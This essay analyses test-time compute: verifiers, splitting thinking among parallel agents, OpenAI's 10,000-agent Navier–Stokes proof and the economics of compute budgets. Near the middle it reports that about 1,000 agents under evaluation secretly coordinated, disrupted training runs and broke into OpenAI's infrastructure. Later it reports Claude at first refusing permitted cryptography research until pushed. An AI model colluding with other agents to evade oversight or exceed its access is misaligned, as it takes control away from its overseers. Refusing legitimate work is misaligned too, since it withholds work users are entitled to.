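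A verifier may also fail when the model changes. One trained on GPT-4's solutions was easily fooled by PaLM 2's. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) argues that the best way to use compute depends on the verifier as well as on the model and the question.

Two years later, Snell's doctoral thesis, *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (2026), adds two limits on this kind of thinking. It takes time, and a model that treats every question separately repeats the same work on related ones. Snell proposes doing some of the work in advance. In context distillation, the developer trains a model to give an answer directly, without the long instructions or written-out steps it would otherwise need, for example when adding eight-digit numbers. In sleep-time compute, the model studies shared background material before any question arrives.

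With sleep-time compute, models reached similar accuracy on adapted AIME problems with much less computation after the question arrived. It lowers the total cost only when enough questions share the same background, and on a software task ordinary thinking did better at higher budgets. Both methods help with delay and repeated work, but neither gives a model a better way to recognise a right answer.

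### What telling the model adds

McFadyen and colleagues ran models with and without feedback on whether their last answer was right. Comparing the two sets of runs shows how much that feedback helps. The table gives each model's gain from its first submission to the best level it reached by resubmitting.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Submissions for 90% of the gain (without / with) |
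|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |

Feedback significantly raised the chance of eventual success only on the first two. The effect was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where models had no tools and could test an idea only by thinking about it further. On the software and mathematics tests, models could run code to check some of their work, which probably explains why feedback helped less there. HealthBench doesn't fit this pattern, though, because models had no tools there either.

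Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam comes from elimination, because a model that learns its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another. The team removed the multiple-choice questions, where a model could have guessed its way to the answer, but the remaining questions still allow some elimination. Successful runs on this test used more submissions with feedback than without, which is consistent with feedback mainly keeping the models searching for longer.

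HealthBench feedback was a score, such as points earned out of those possible, and didn't name the criteria the answer had missed. No run ever earned full marks. Knowing only that an answer is mediocre apparently doesn't help much in improving it.

The comparison understates the value of a verifier. A run counted as correct if any of its submissions was right, so even the runs without feedback relied on the researchers' answer key to pick out the right one. The table therefore measures only the value of telling the model during the run whether a submission is right. A real user without an answer key would have to take the last submission or choose one, and would usually do worse. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks.

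### A perfect verifier on hard problems

If checking were the only obstacle, extra attempts with a perfect verifier should solve almost any problem. In 2025, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft simulated such a verifier in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* by counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Across nine models and eight kinds of task, five attempts with the perfect verifier always beat a single attempt.

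Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. GPT-4o answered 48.1% of the GPQA science questions correctly on an average attempt and 74.2% with the best of five, close to the 77.7% that the reasoning model o3-mini got in a single attempt. But each question has four options, so random guessing with five attempts and a perfect verifier would get 76% (1 − 0.75^5). The logic puzzles in the same study are harder to guess, and GPT-4o improved only from 13% to 35% on them.

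The team then let GPT-4o make up to 256 attempts. On the 2025 AIME, its score rose by about the same amount each time the number of attempts doubled. The team also tested it on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places. GPT-4o went from 42% to 95% on easy versions but showed no significant improvement on hard ones, and even a perfect verifier can't select a correct solution if the model never produces one.

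The travelling salesman problem also shows that a verifier can be useful even if it can't confirm that an answer is right. Proving that a route is the shortest is generally very hard, but comparing two routes only requires adding up their lengths. A model can therefore make 256 attempts and keep the shortest route. If the best possible route is among them, the model will keep it, but without proof that it could stop searching.

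### Bubble sort and merge sort

In the conversation that The Transcript Desk published, Francois Chaubard and Noam Brown used bubble sort and merge sort to discuss whether this kind of comparison is enough for discovery. Bubble sort sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results. In Chaubard's example, every answer can be checked, but a model that has seen only bubble sort would at best learn to do bubble sort perfectly.

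Brown replied that, with varied training data, any chance above zero is enough, because a faster sort is easy to recognise. He compared this to people banging rocks together for a long time before someone made fire and noticed that it mattered. Chaubard replied that random search over programs would be hopelessly slow without a good sense of where to look. Brown agreed that with a better sense of where to look, you find useful things sooner.

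Brown is right that a better sorting algorithm can be recognized as better, provided the verifier measures speed on lists long enough for the difference to show. To sort 1,000 items, bubble sort can need 499,500 comparisons, while merge sort needs at most about 9,000, so anyone who times the two programs will notice. But the check in Chaubard's example is only whether the list comes out sorted. Both methods pass it, so training or searching against that check would not favor merge sort.

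Whether a model can find a correct answer by repeated attempts depends almost entirely on p, the chance that a single attempt is correct. A short merge sort program might take 100 tokens. If the model has a 90% chance of giving the right token at each step, it writes the whole program once in about 38,000 attempts, which would cost a little over $100 at GPT-5.5's launch price. If the chance at each step is 50%, it needs about 10^30 attempts, which no budget could cover. There are many ways to write merge sort, so the real odds are better than this, but the number of attempts is still just as sensitive to the chance at each step. Brown's "non-zero" covers both cases and is technically true of almost any language model.

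Experiments have produced cases like Chaubard's. Bradley Brown and colleagues had eight Pythia models write 10,000 programs for each CodeContests problem. None of the models solved any of the problems, although running the tests would have identified a correct program. Gemma 2B, another small model, went from solving 0.02% of the same problems to 7.1% as it made more attempts. The researchers suspect that Pythia had seen less code in training. Noam Brown also failed to get a better poker algorithm from recent models. Checking was probably not the main obstacle there either, because researchers can measure how well a poker strategy plays.

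The unit distance disproof supports Noam Brown's case, since OpenAI's model found an unexpected route to it and mathematicians could check the result. But the model's training data surely included number theory, so the model combined ideas that were already in that data. Chaubard's thought experiment removes that prior knowledge.

A direct test would take fairly little compute. Researchers could train a series of small models on programs that include no algorithms like merge sort, adding more varied material to the training data each time. They would then sample a million sorting programs from each model and time them on long lists. If a faster method appeared more often as the training data became more varied, that would support Brown's account of why diverse data matter. If none ever appeared, Chaubard's objection would apply well beyond bubble sort.

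### Writing and strategy

Nothing measures the quality of a novel or a company's strategy as clearly as a stopwatch measures speed. In 2017 Brown said, with more than 90% confidence, that no AI would write a thought-provoking novel within ten years. Brown now thinks existing models could probably do it with a suitable scaffold, and that the main difficulty is length, since a novel runs to at least 100,000 tokens and may take a person more than a year to write. Chaubard responded to the prediction by asking, "thought-provoking to whom?" More compute can allow a longer text, but no one can judge whether the hundredth draft is better than the first without answering that question.

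HealthBench, where doctors wrote the marking criteria and a language model applied them, is the closest thing to evidence on open-ended work. The models being tested tended to abandon good answers, which suggests that they could write a better response and still fail to recognise it.

The marking is also noisy. When McFadyen and colleagues compared their judge with two stronger models, the differences in score had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge scored too high about as often as too low, so the team argues that the errors cancel out. That holds for an average, but keeping only the highest-scoring answer favors answers whose scores were too high. If the errors were independent, the highest-scoring of three equally good answers would score about 0.2 too high on average. The errors tend to cluster on the same questions, which reduces the effect, but some of the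 apparent gain from resubmitting could still be noise.

Bradley Brown and colleagues suggest making more tasks checkable, for example by translating a mathematical statement into a formal language that a proof checker can read. That works for mathematics, but it's hard to see how to do the same for a short story. Balachandran and colleagues left social and ethical judgement out of their tests. They note that people have reported gains from longer thinking on such tasks, but that the gains might come from training on human preferences instead.

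An experiment could test whether extra compute fails to help because the model writes poor drafts or because it chooses poorly among them. Researchers would give a model one, ten and a hundred times the usual budget to write short stories or business plans, keep every draft, and have the model submit one from each set. A panel of experts would also pick the best draft from each set. A second panel would then compare all the picks without knowing the budget for each draft or who chose it. The second panel is necessary because the first panel's choices would depend partly on chance.

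If the experts' picks improved with the budget and the model's didn't, the model would be writing better drafts than it can identify, and a better verifier would make the extra compute useful. If neither improved, more drafts wouldn't help, whoever chose among them. For strategy, the researchers could use real decisions whose results became known only after the model's training data ended, and judge the answers against those results.

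## How far thinking can be split among parallel agents

Being able to check an answer doesn't help much if the model takes years to produce it. A chain of thought is serial, because the model computes each token from all the tokens before it. Extra chips let a company serve more users at once, but they speed up a single answer only up to a point. In the interview with Patel, Brown gave three years as an example of a wait nobody would accept. At 50 tokens per second, one agent would write about 4.7 billion tokens in that time, and spending more on hardware wouldn't raise that total much.

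Parallel compute gets around this by having several agents work at once. Two numbers describe how well that goes. The speedup is the time one agent needs divided by the time the team needs. The token overhead is the number of tokens the team uses divided by the number one agent uses. If n agents all write at the same speed from start to finish, then

overhead = n / speedup

If four agents finish in a quarter of the time one agent would take, the overhead is 1 and they waste no tokens. If they finish in half the time, the overhead is 2, so halving the wait takes twice the tokens.

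### Where the extra tokens go

Brown argues that parallel work is inefficient because each agent has only part of the context. An agent that has ruled out an approach can still use the details an hour later, while its teammates have at most a short note about it.

Agents also repeat each other's work. If ten agents each pick one of ten equally promising approaches without consulting each other, they cover 6.5 of the ten on average (10 × (1 − 0.9^10)), so about a third of their work duplicates a teammate's.

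Agents duplicate less work when they talk to each other, but talking uses tokens too. If every agent writes a 1,000-token report and reads all the others, a team of four reads 12,000 tokens in total and a team of 16 reads 240,000. In a team of 10,000, each agent would have to read about 10 million tokens, 25 times the size of a 400,000-token context window.

Large teams therefore pass on only part of what they find. In OpenAI's multi-agent setup for developers, a lead agent divides the task among subagents and combines their results. If a subagent makes a doubtful assumption and doesn't report it, the lead agent may build on it. OpenAI suggests telling the model when to use subagents, so that it adds them only where the extra tokens are likely to improve the result.

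Splitting a task can also save tokens. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* gives the example of five independent subtasks. An agent that does them in order still has the first four in its context when it reaches the fifth. If each subtask takes 20 turns and each turn adds 1,000 tokens, one agent rereading its whole history at every turn processes about 5 million tokens, while five separate agents process about 1 million in total. The difference in price is smaller, because OpenAI discounts repeated input by 90%.

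So the loss depends on how easily the task can be divided. Brown ranked some tasks by how well they split, in a part of the interview that appears in Chinese in 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*. Mathematics splits well, and so does web research, where agents can read different sources. Brown suspects that writing a novel hardly splits at all, and that 10,000 agents would help about as much as 10,000 people would.

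### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues measured the simplest kind of parallel work, in which the runs never communicate. They reused the runs from their main experiment to estimate scores when a fixed token budget is split evenly among one, two, five or ten runs. A task counts as solved if any run solves it. The table gives average scores across the six models at the largest budget.

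| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Gain in points | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23 to 30 million |

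Splitting the thinking among ten runs helped a lot on the two question-and-answer tests and little on the other three, where the model works in a persistent environment, such as a folder of code that changes as the model edits it. Each run has to explore that environment before it can do anything useful, so ten runs repeat that work ten times. Splitting helped on SWE-Bench Pro only once each of the ten runs had at least 2.3 million tokens, while 2,300 tokens each was enough on HealthBench.

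The way runs ended probably inflates the two large gains. Without feedback, nearly all the runs on those tests stopped early because the model kept repeating its answer. One long run often left most of its budget unspent, while ten runs started fresh ten times and may well have used more tokens in total. The gains are good evidence that restarting beats repeating the same answer, but weaker evidence that ten short runs use tokens better than one run that keeps producing new ideas. Counting a group of runs as successful if any one of them succeeds also assumes a verifier that can pick out the right run, which is hard to find in medicine. McFadyen and colleagues checked that unreliable marking wasn't behind the gains.

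On all five tests, newer models gained less from splitting their thinking among parallel runs. On FrontierMath at the largest budget, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten runs than with one, though with only twelve problems this is weak evidence. Newer models leave fewer unsolved tasks for extra runs to solve, which could explain some of the trend. But the trend also fits Brown's view that models are getting better at using one long stretch of thinking.

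### Four agents in GPT-5.6

Agents that divide the work and share results might do better than isolated runs. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced a model family released in July, compares a single agent with a setting called ultra, in which four agents work together by default. The comparison uses BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure facts on the web, and SEC-Bench Pro, which tests how well they write working demonstrations of software weaknesses.

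| Test | One agent | Four agents | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
| BrowseComp | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

OpenAI also plotted scores against time, and reports that extra agents gave stronger results sooner on all three tests. Discussing those charts in the interview, Brown estimated that on some tests four agents need roughly half the time of one and cost twice as much, an overhead of 2, and that 16 agents are slightly less efficient than four.

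OpenAI estimated the times by simulation, from how its models behave in ordinary use. It based the times on its fast service but the costs on its regular prices, so a customer paying the regular price would wait longer than the charts suggest. It treated one agent and four the same way, so the comparison between them should still be roughly right.

The comparison can't separate the effect of splitting the work from the effect of using more tokens. If ultra uses around twice the tokens, a single agent with double the token budget might have gained the same two or three points, only more slowly. This doesn't matter to a customer in a hurry, but showing whether a team thinks as well per token as one agent would take a test at equal tokens, which is missing.

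### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that such a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

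The work began on 1 September, after OpenAI's staff heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. They set an unreleased model, much stronger than GPT-6 Astra, to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems. They divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down.

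Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them to the others, and switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

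A group of about 10,000 agents reached the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. By then the agents had written about 130 billion tokens on the problem and sent 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems it attempted, more than half of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes.

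According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of the progress he and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had made together and adopted their method, but OpenAI denies this.

At 50 tokens per second, a single agent would need 82 years to write 130 billion tokens. In August, OpenAI previewed a mode that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster, but even at that speed the agent would need about six years. Patel estimated that one person would need 4,000 years of full-time work to do that much thinking, and he was surprised that the penalty for splitting it among parallel agents wasn't larger.

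Nobody knows how large the penalty was. Cutting 82 years to 88 hours is a speedup of about 8,200 from 10,000 agents, so the penalty was small if one agent would also have needed 130 billion tokens. But if token use doubles with every fourfold increase in agents, as it roughly did from one agent to four in Brown's account of GPT-5.6, then 10,000 agents use 100 times as many tokens as one. In that case, a single agent could have found the proof with 1.3 billion tokens, in about ten months. Both possibilities are consistent with what OpenAI has published.

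The agents sent one message for every 48,000 tokens they wrote, so they probably did most of their work alone. That keeps communication overhead low, but it means they could duplicate a lot of each other's work.

Part of the run was also serial, because the Navier–Stokes agents built on the Euler proof. Adding more of those agents earlier would not have made the proof available any sooner.

Brown gives the multi-agent system less than 10% of the credit for the result. Brown thinks the main reason for it is that OpenAI had trained a very strong general model that could work for a long time, and that the agent teams got too much attention because they are new and flashy. Brown had good reason to claim more for them, since Brown works on multi-agent systems and OpenAI made agent teams a main product on 29 September, as 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说*.

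Still, the 10% is a judgement with no measurement behind it. One copy of the model would have needed at least months, and 10,000 copies of a much weaker model would probably have found nothing. When a result needs both a strong model and many copies, it isn't clear what dividing the credit between them means. The Euler proof is the best support for Brown's view, since fewer than 100 agents were enough.

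Brown told Patel that "we don't have very good science on multi-agent scaling" at this size. OpenAI has published measurements up to about 16 agents. It could extend them to 64, 128 and 256, but Brown thinks it will be very hard to find out how much 10,000 agents add over 1,000, because each run is expensive. Navier–Stokes is a single data point, with no one-agent run for comparison.

### When each agent leaves the checking to the others

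Teams may also fail in ways that token counts don't show. For example, each agent might check less carefully because it expects a teammate to catch any mistake.

This can cancel the benefit of a team. For example, if one agent working alone catches a certain mistake 80% of the time, three agents that check just as carefully and independently miss it less than 1% of the time. But if each of the three checks only a third of the time, the team misses it 39% of the time, about twice as often as the single agent.

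Agents can also cooperate when nobody wants them to. Brown told Patel that about 1,000 agents, which OpenAI was evaluating separately during training, found an unexpected way to communicate and began to coordinate. According to 许, they disrupted training and evaluation runs and eventually broke into part of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI suspects they learned to do this from training in which every other agent was a partner. Brown attributes this to the model's values rather than the multi-agent design, and prefers cooperative agents to ones trained to deceive each other, though OpenAI's staff disagree about this.

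### Experiments that have to run in order

Mathematics is close to the best case for parallel thinking, because almost none of the work has to wait for the outside world. Brown expects AI research to speed up much less, because the next experiment often depends on the last one's result and smarter agents don't make a training run finish sooner.

If experiments take up a share x of the time a project needs, and the thinking becomes f times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

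1 / (x + (1 − x)/f)

Experiments take almost none of the time in mathematics, so thinking 100 times faster finishes a proof almost 100 times sooner. If experiments take a third of a project's time, the same speedup in thinking makes the whole project only 2.9 times faster, and if they take 60%, only 1.7 times faster.

Brown thinks a threefold speedup of AI research would already be enormous, given how fast the field moves, but he doesn't rule out 50% or tenfold. If thinking speed were unlimited, a 50% speedup would mean that experiments take up two-thirds of research time today, a threefold speedup a third, and a tenfold speedup a tenth. Most of the uncertainty in Brown's forecast could therefore come down to that share, which a laboratory can measure from its own records.

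Running experiments in parallel instead of in sequence takes much more compute when each result determines what to run next. Suppose a project needs ten one-week experiments, and each has two possible results that lead to different next experiments. To finish in one week instead of ten, a team could run every experiment it might need at once. That is 1,023 experiments instead of ten, or about 100 times the compute. Each further step in the sequence roughly doubles the total.

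This limit may be less strict for two reasons. First, better thinking may be able to replace some experiments, presumably by choosing more informative ones. When Patel asked how much progress would suffer if OpenAI had a hundredth of its compute but the smartest people in the world, Brown agreed that it would slow down noticeably, but not a hundredfold. Second, Brown points out that machine-learning problems usually come with a number to improve, which makes them easier for AI than deciding which branch of mathematics is worth exploring.

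Second, parallel agents can shorten some experiments. Epoch AI notes that training methods are hard to improve when testing a change takes several days, and that this gets worse as models take on longer tasks. If a team of agents finishes a test task in one day instead of the four a single agent needs, researchers get their result three days earlier. Parallel agents don't shorten the training run itself, so Brown's limit still holds for experiments that have to train a large model from scratch.

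### Solving the same problem with fewer agents

The Euler problem would be a good place to measure the overhead. Nearly 100 agents working for 50 hours is about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with 880,000 for Navier–Stokes if all 10,000 agents ran throughout. With no overhead, one agent would need seven months for Euler and 16 agents would need 13 days. If the overhead doubles with every fourfold increase in agents, one agent would need only about three weeks. OpenAI could run teams of one, four, 16 and 64 agents to see which estimate is closer, as long as it used a version of the model from before the proof existed and gave the agents no access to the published proof.

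The test would need to cover more than one problem, because a lucky idea can save weeks in any single run. Repeating it on a dozen recently solved problems, several times for each team size, would give a usable average. The researchers would record the time to the first correct proof and all the tokens used, including those the agents read. A second set of runs in which the agents couldn't message each other would show how much of the benefit comes from cooperation and how much from making more attempts.

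If the total number of tokens hardly rose up to 64 agents, Brown's caution about efficiency would matter little in mathematics, and a buyer could add agents to finish sooner at almost no extra cost. If the total kept doubling each time the number of agents quadrupled, 99% of the tokens in a 10,000-agent run would be overhead, and anyone able to wait would do better with fewer agents thinking for longer. Software would need a separate test, with agents editing the same code, because McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget helped least there.

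## How much compute a hard problem is worth

A buyer who knows how quickly a larger budget raises the chance of success still has to decide when to stop paying. Brown argues that some answers justify enormous spending, and combining his argument with a logarithmic returns curve gives a figure for how much to spend on a particular answer.

### The best budget

Suppose a right answer is worth V dollars to the buyer and a wrong one is worth nothing. With a budget of C dollars, the chance of success is

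p(C) = a + b·log10(C)

This is the straight line from the o1 chart, with compute in dollars and the score as a probability between 0 and 1. On average the buyer gains V·p(C) − C. One more dollar adds V·b/(C·ln 10) to the expected value, where ln 10 is about 2.3. The buyer should stop when that amount falls to one dollar, which happens at

C* = V·b / ln 10

If the answer is worth $1 million and each tenfold increase in spending adds ten percentage points to the chance of solving the problem (b = 0.1), C* is about $43,000. Spending ten times as much would cost an extra $391,000 and add only $100,000 of expected value, while spending a tenth as much would save $39,000 and lose $100,000 of expected value.

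| Value of the answer | Best budget at 3 points per tenfold | At 10 points | At 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1.30 | $4.30 | $13 |
| $10,000 | $130 | $430 | $1,300 |
| $1 million | $13,000 | $43,000 | $130,000 |
| $100 million | $1.3 million | $4.3 million | $13 million |

If each tenfold increase in compute adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, the best budget is always 4.3% of what the answer is worth. A flatter curve lowers that share in proportion. At ten points, Brown's range of budgets from a cent to a million dollars corresponds to answers worth between 23 cents and $23 million. But a problem worth ten times as much, with ten times the budget, is only ten points more likely to be solved, which is Ord's complaint about the same curve.

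The height of the line, a, doesn't affect the best budget, C*, but it does affect whether the problem is worth attempting. The expected gain at C* is V·(p − b/ln 10), where p is the chance of success at that budget, so p has to be above b/ln 10, or 4.3%.

Overspending by a given factor is worse than underspending by the same factor. In the $1 million example, a budget ten times too large costs the buyer $291,000 in expected value, while one ten times too small costs $61,000. Being off by a factor of two in either direction costs less than $14,000, so a rough estimate of V or b is good enough.

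The formula assumes that the buyer always spends the whole budget. If a verifier lets the model stop at its first right answer, the buyer pays for later tokens only when the earlier ones have failed, and the best spending limit rises to V·b/((1 − p)·ln 10). If the chance of success at $43,000 is 50%, the best limit is about $93,000.

### Where the formula fails

The line can't hold as the success rate nears 100%. If an answer is worth $1 million and a model already succeeds 97% of the time for $1,000, any further improvement is worth at most $30,000, yet the formula still gives $43,000.

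When a model's chance of solving a problem is near zero, a small budget doesn't improve it. Suppose a model has no chance of solving a problem with less than $100,000 of compute, and its chance rises by ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in spending after that. If the answer is worth less than about $6.3 million, the best budget is zero. Just above that value, the best budget jumps to about $272,000.

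When performance plateaus, extra compute isn't worth using, however valuable the problem is. On HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain beyond 16,000 tokens, so a more valuable medical answer doesn't justify a longer attempt of the same kind.

Nobody knows the curve relating compute to the chance of solving a famous open problem. Researchers can measure b on a benchmark of similar problems, but open problems are probably harder. If Rybin's guess about minor open problems is right, the chance of solving one picked at random never exceeds 0.4%, so even an answer worth $1 million justifies spending at most $4,000 on compute.

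If nobody can check the result, the buyer also has to count the loss L from acting on a wrong answer. Acting makes sense only if the answer's chance of being right is above L/(V + L), where V is the value of a right answer. For a treatment decision worth $1 million if right and costing $4 million if wrong, that threshold is 80%. A verifier removes most of this problem because the buyer can throw wrong answers away.

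V is the value to whoever pays for the compute. If a company can keep only 1% of the benefit of a discovery, its best budget is 1% of what would be best for society. This affects mathematics and basic science most, because anyone can use a theorem once it is public.

### Cost per success and its low point

Irregular measures cost per success, which is total spending divided by the number of successes. The table gives it for the invented problem, along with the expected gain for a buyer who values the answer at $10 million.

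| Budget | Chance of success | Cost per success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 1.8% | $8.5 million | $26,000 |
| $272,000 | 4.3% | $6.3 million | $163,000 |
| $434,000 | 6.4% | $6.8 million | $203,000 |
| $1 million | 10% | $10 million | 0 |
| $3 million | 14.8% | $20.3 million | −$1.5 million |

Cost per success is lowest, at $6.3 million, with a budget of $272,000, so the problem is worth attempting only if an answer is worth at least $6.3 million. This buyer values an answer at $10 million and should spend $434,000, because the added chance of success is worth the extra money even though the cost per success rises.

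If runs were independent, the buyer would do even better by repeating $272,000 runs until one succeeded. But on an unsolved problem, each failure is evidence that the model can't solve it at all.

Irregular and AISI found the same fall and rise on the difficult cybersecurity tasks in their tests. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. In AISI's runs, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, as the formula assumes. Irregular's average run cost under $1 on easier tasks, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 on a few. The success rate on its hard tasks had risen from almost zero to roughly 60%. If that rate applies to a $20 run, a success costs about $33.

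The token limit that uses the fewest tokens per success can be far below the one needed to show what a model can do. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every run uses its full allowance, a success takes 40 million tokens at the smaller limit and 167 million at the larger one. A company with many similar tasks should prefer the smaller limit. Someone who needs a particular task solved may have good reason to use four times as many tokens per success, because the task may be one of the roughly 8% that AISI's models solved only with more than 10 million tokens.

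### A person, a stronger model, or a later date

If a person could supply an answer for $5,000, a model's answer is worth at most $5,000, however much depends on it. If the buyer would hire someone whenever the model failed, a success saves only that person's fee, so the fee replaces V. For an hour of software engineering, at Ord's figure of $120, the best budget is about $5 if each tenfold increase in compute raises the success rate by ten percentage points, and about $16 if it raises the rate by 30.

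Estimates of what it would cost to have people do the hardest work are mostly guesses. The blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that translating OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into Lean by hand would take 132,800 person-hours, or about 64 years of full-time work. A reader commenting on the post guessed that OpenAI had used $1 million to $2 million of compute for the translation, which they equated with about 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. That implies a rate of $100 to $200 an hour, so the work by hand would cost $13 million to $27 million. The model finished in 17 hours and, on these figures, cost about one-thirteenth as much, though nobody has confirmed the compute cost.

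A stronger model at lower effort may be better value than a weaker one at high effort. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra and $10 for the smaller GPT-6 Sol. The same money buys five times as many tokens from Sol, which is 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. At b = 0.1, or 10 points per tenfold increase, those extra tokens add seven points, so Astra is the better choice if it scores more than seven points higher than Sol at an equal number of tokens. If the curve rises 30 points per tenfold increase, Astra's lead has to be more than 21 points. On the hardest problems, Sol may have no chance at any budget, and then the price difference doesn't matter.

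The buyer can also wait for cheaper tokens. If the price falls tenfold, the whole line shifts up by b and C* doesn't change. The buyer should still spend $43,000, but the chance of success is ten percentage points higher, which is worth $100,000 on a $1 million answer. Waiting for that price cut is worthwhile only if the delay costs less than $100,000. Brown estimates that each new release cuts the cost of a result like the unit distance disproof by a factor of ten to a hundred. That makes waiting attractive for a problem that has been open for decades, unless the buyer wants to be first.

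### What hard problems have cost

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives the clearest cost figures. HAWK, a digital signature scheme for proving who sent a message, was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key strength. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges developers. The same money would buy 500 to 1,000 hours of a mathematician's time at $100 to $200 an hour.

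Anthropic spent about the same on a second result, a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Claude at first declined to try, writing that nobody could improve on existing work, and a researcher had to push it several times. It wrote a billion tokens. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that the method was correct. The $100,000 excludes their time, which would add roughly $30,000 to $65,000 at the same hourly rate. The HAWK attack was easier to check because the researchers could run it from start to finish.

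The Navier–Stokes bill can only be estimated, because OpenAI used an unreleased model that has no price. The nearest substitute is the standard rate in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, $50 per million output tokens, which gives $6.5 million for the 130 billion output tokens. LiteLLM, a software library for calling different companies' models, lists half-price rates for jobs that can wait, $75 per million when inputs are very long, and double rates for priority service. Depending on which rates apply, the estimate ranges from about $3.3 million to $19.5 million.

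These figures cover only what the agents wrote. If an agent rereads 100,000 stored tokens for every 1,000 it writes, the reading costs twice as much as the writing, even at OpenAI's discounted price of $1 per million stored tokens. Anthropic's AES bill, which includes reading, works out to $100 per million output tokens, and at that rate Navier–Stokes would cost $13 million. But OpenAI pays less than its customers do, and its executives told reporters that the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

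The software developer Simon Willison puts the cost of the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote across all the problems they tried at $15 million. That total is the better measure of what a Millennium proof cost, because nobody knew beforehand which problem the agents would solve, although it also covers the Euler result.

If each tenfold increase in spending on compute adds ten percentage points to the chance of solving a problem, $6.5 million is the best budget for an answer worth about $150 million, and $15 million for one worth $345 million. The Clay Institute's prize is $1 million, and OpenAI doesn't intend to claim it. Kovac (2026) reports in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* that engineering uses may be years away, if they ever come. The spending makes more sense as a demonstration of OpenAI's models, which benefits the company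 itself.

Brown used the Riemann hypothesis as his example of a proof worth paying for. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge announced a proof, written with Claude, on 20 November 2026, and several independent proof checkers confirmed it, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge did not disclose how much compute the proof took, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out, so its cost is still unknown.

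The published facts give only a lower bound on the compute used. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, so at a guess of 15 tokens a line, writing it out once takes 255 million tokens, or about $13,000 at GPT-6 Astra's price. Finding the proof must have taken far more. Alpöge's timeline, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

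In an earlier and smaller advance on the same problem, an unreleased version of Claude used 31 million output tokens to raise the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic says that the model's first 650 ideas all failed, and that a second session with about 60 subagents took a day and a half. At $50 per million, those output tokens would cost about $1,550. OpenAI's unit distance disproof cost under $1,000, according to *GPT-Next Solves an 80-Year-Old Math Problem for Less Than $1,000*.

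| Result | Cost of compute | Where the figure comes from | Value that makes it the best budget (10 points per tenfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof | under $1,000 | press report | under $23,000 |
| Partial result on the zeta function | about $1,550 | estimate, output only | $36,000 |
| HAWK attack | about $100,000 | Anthropic | $2.3 million |
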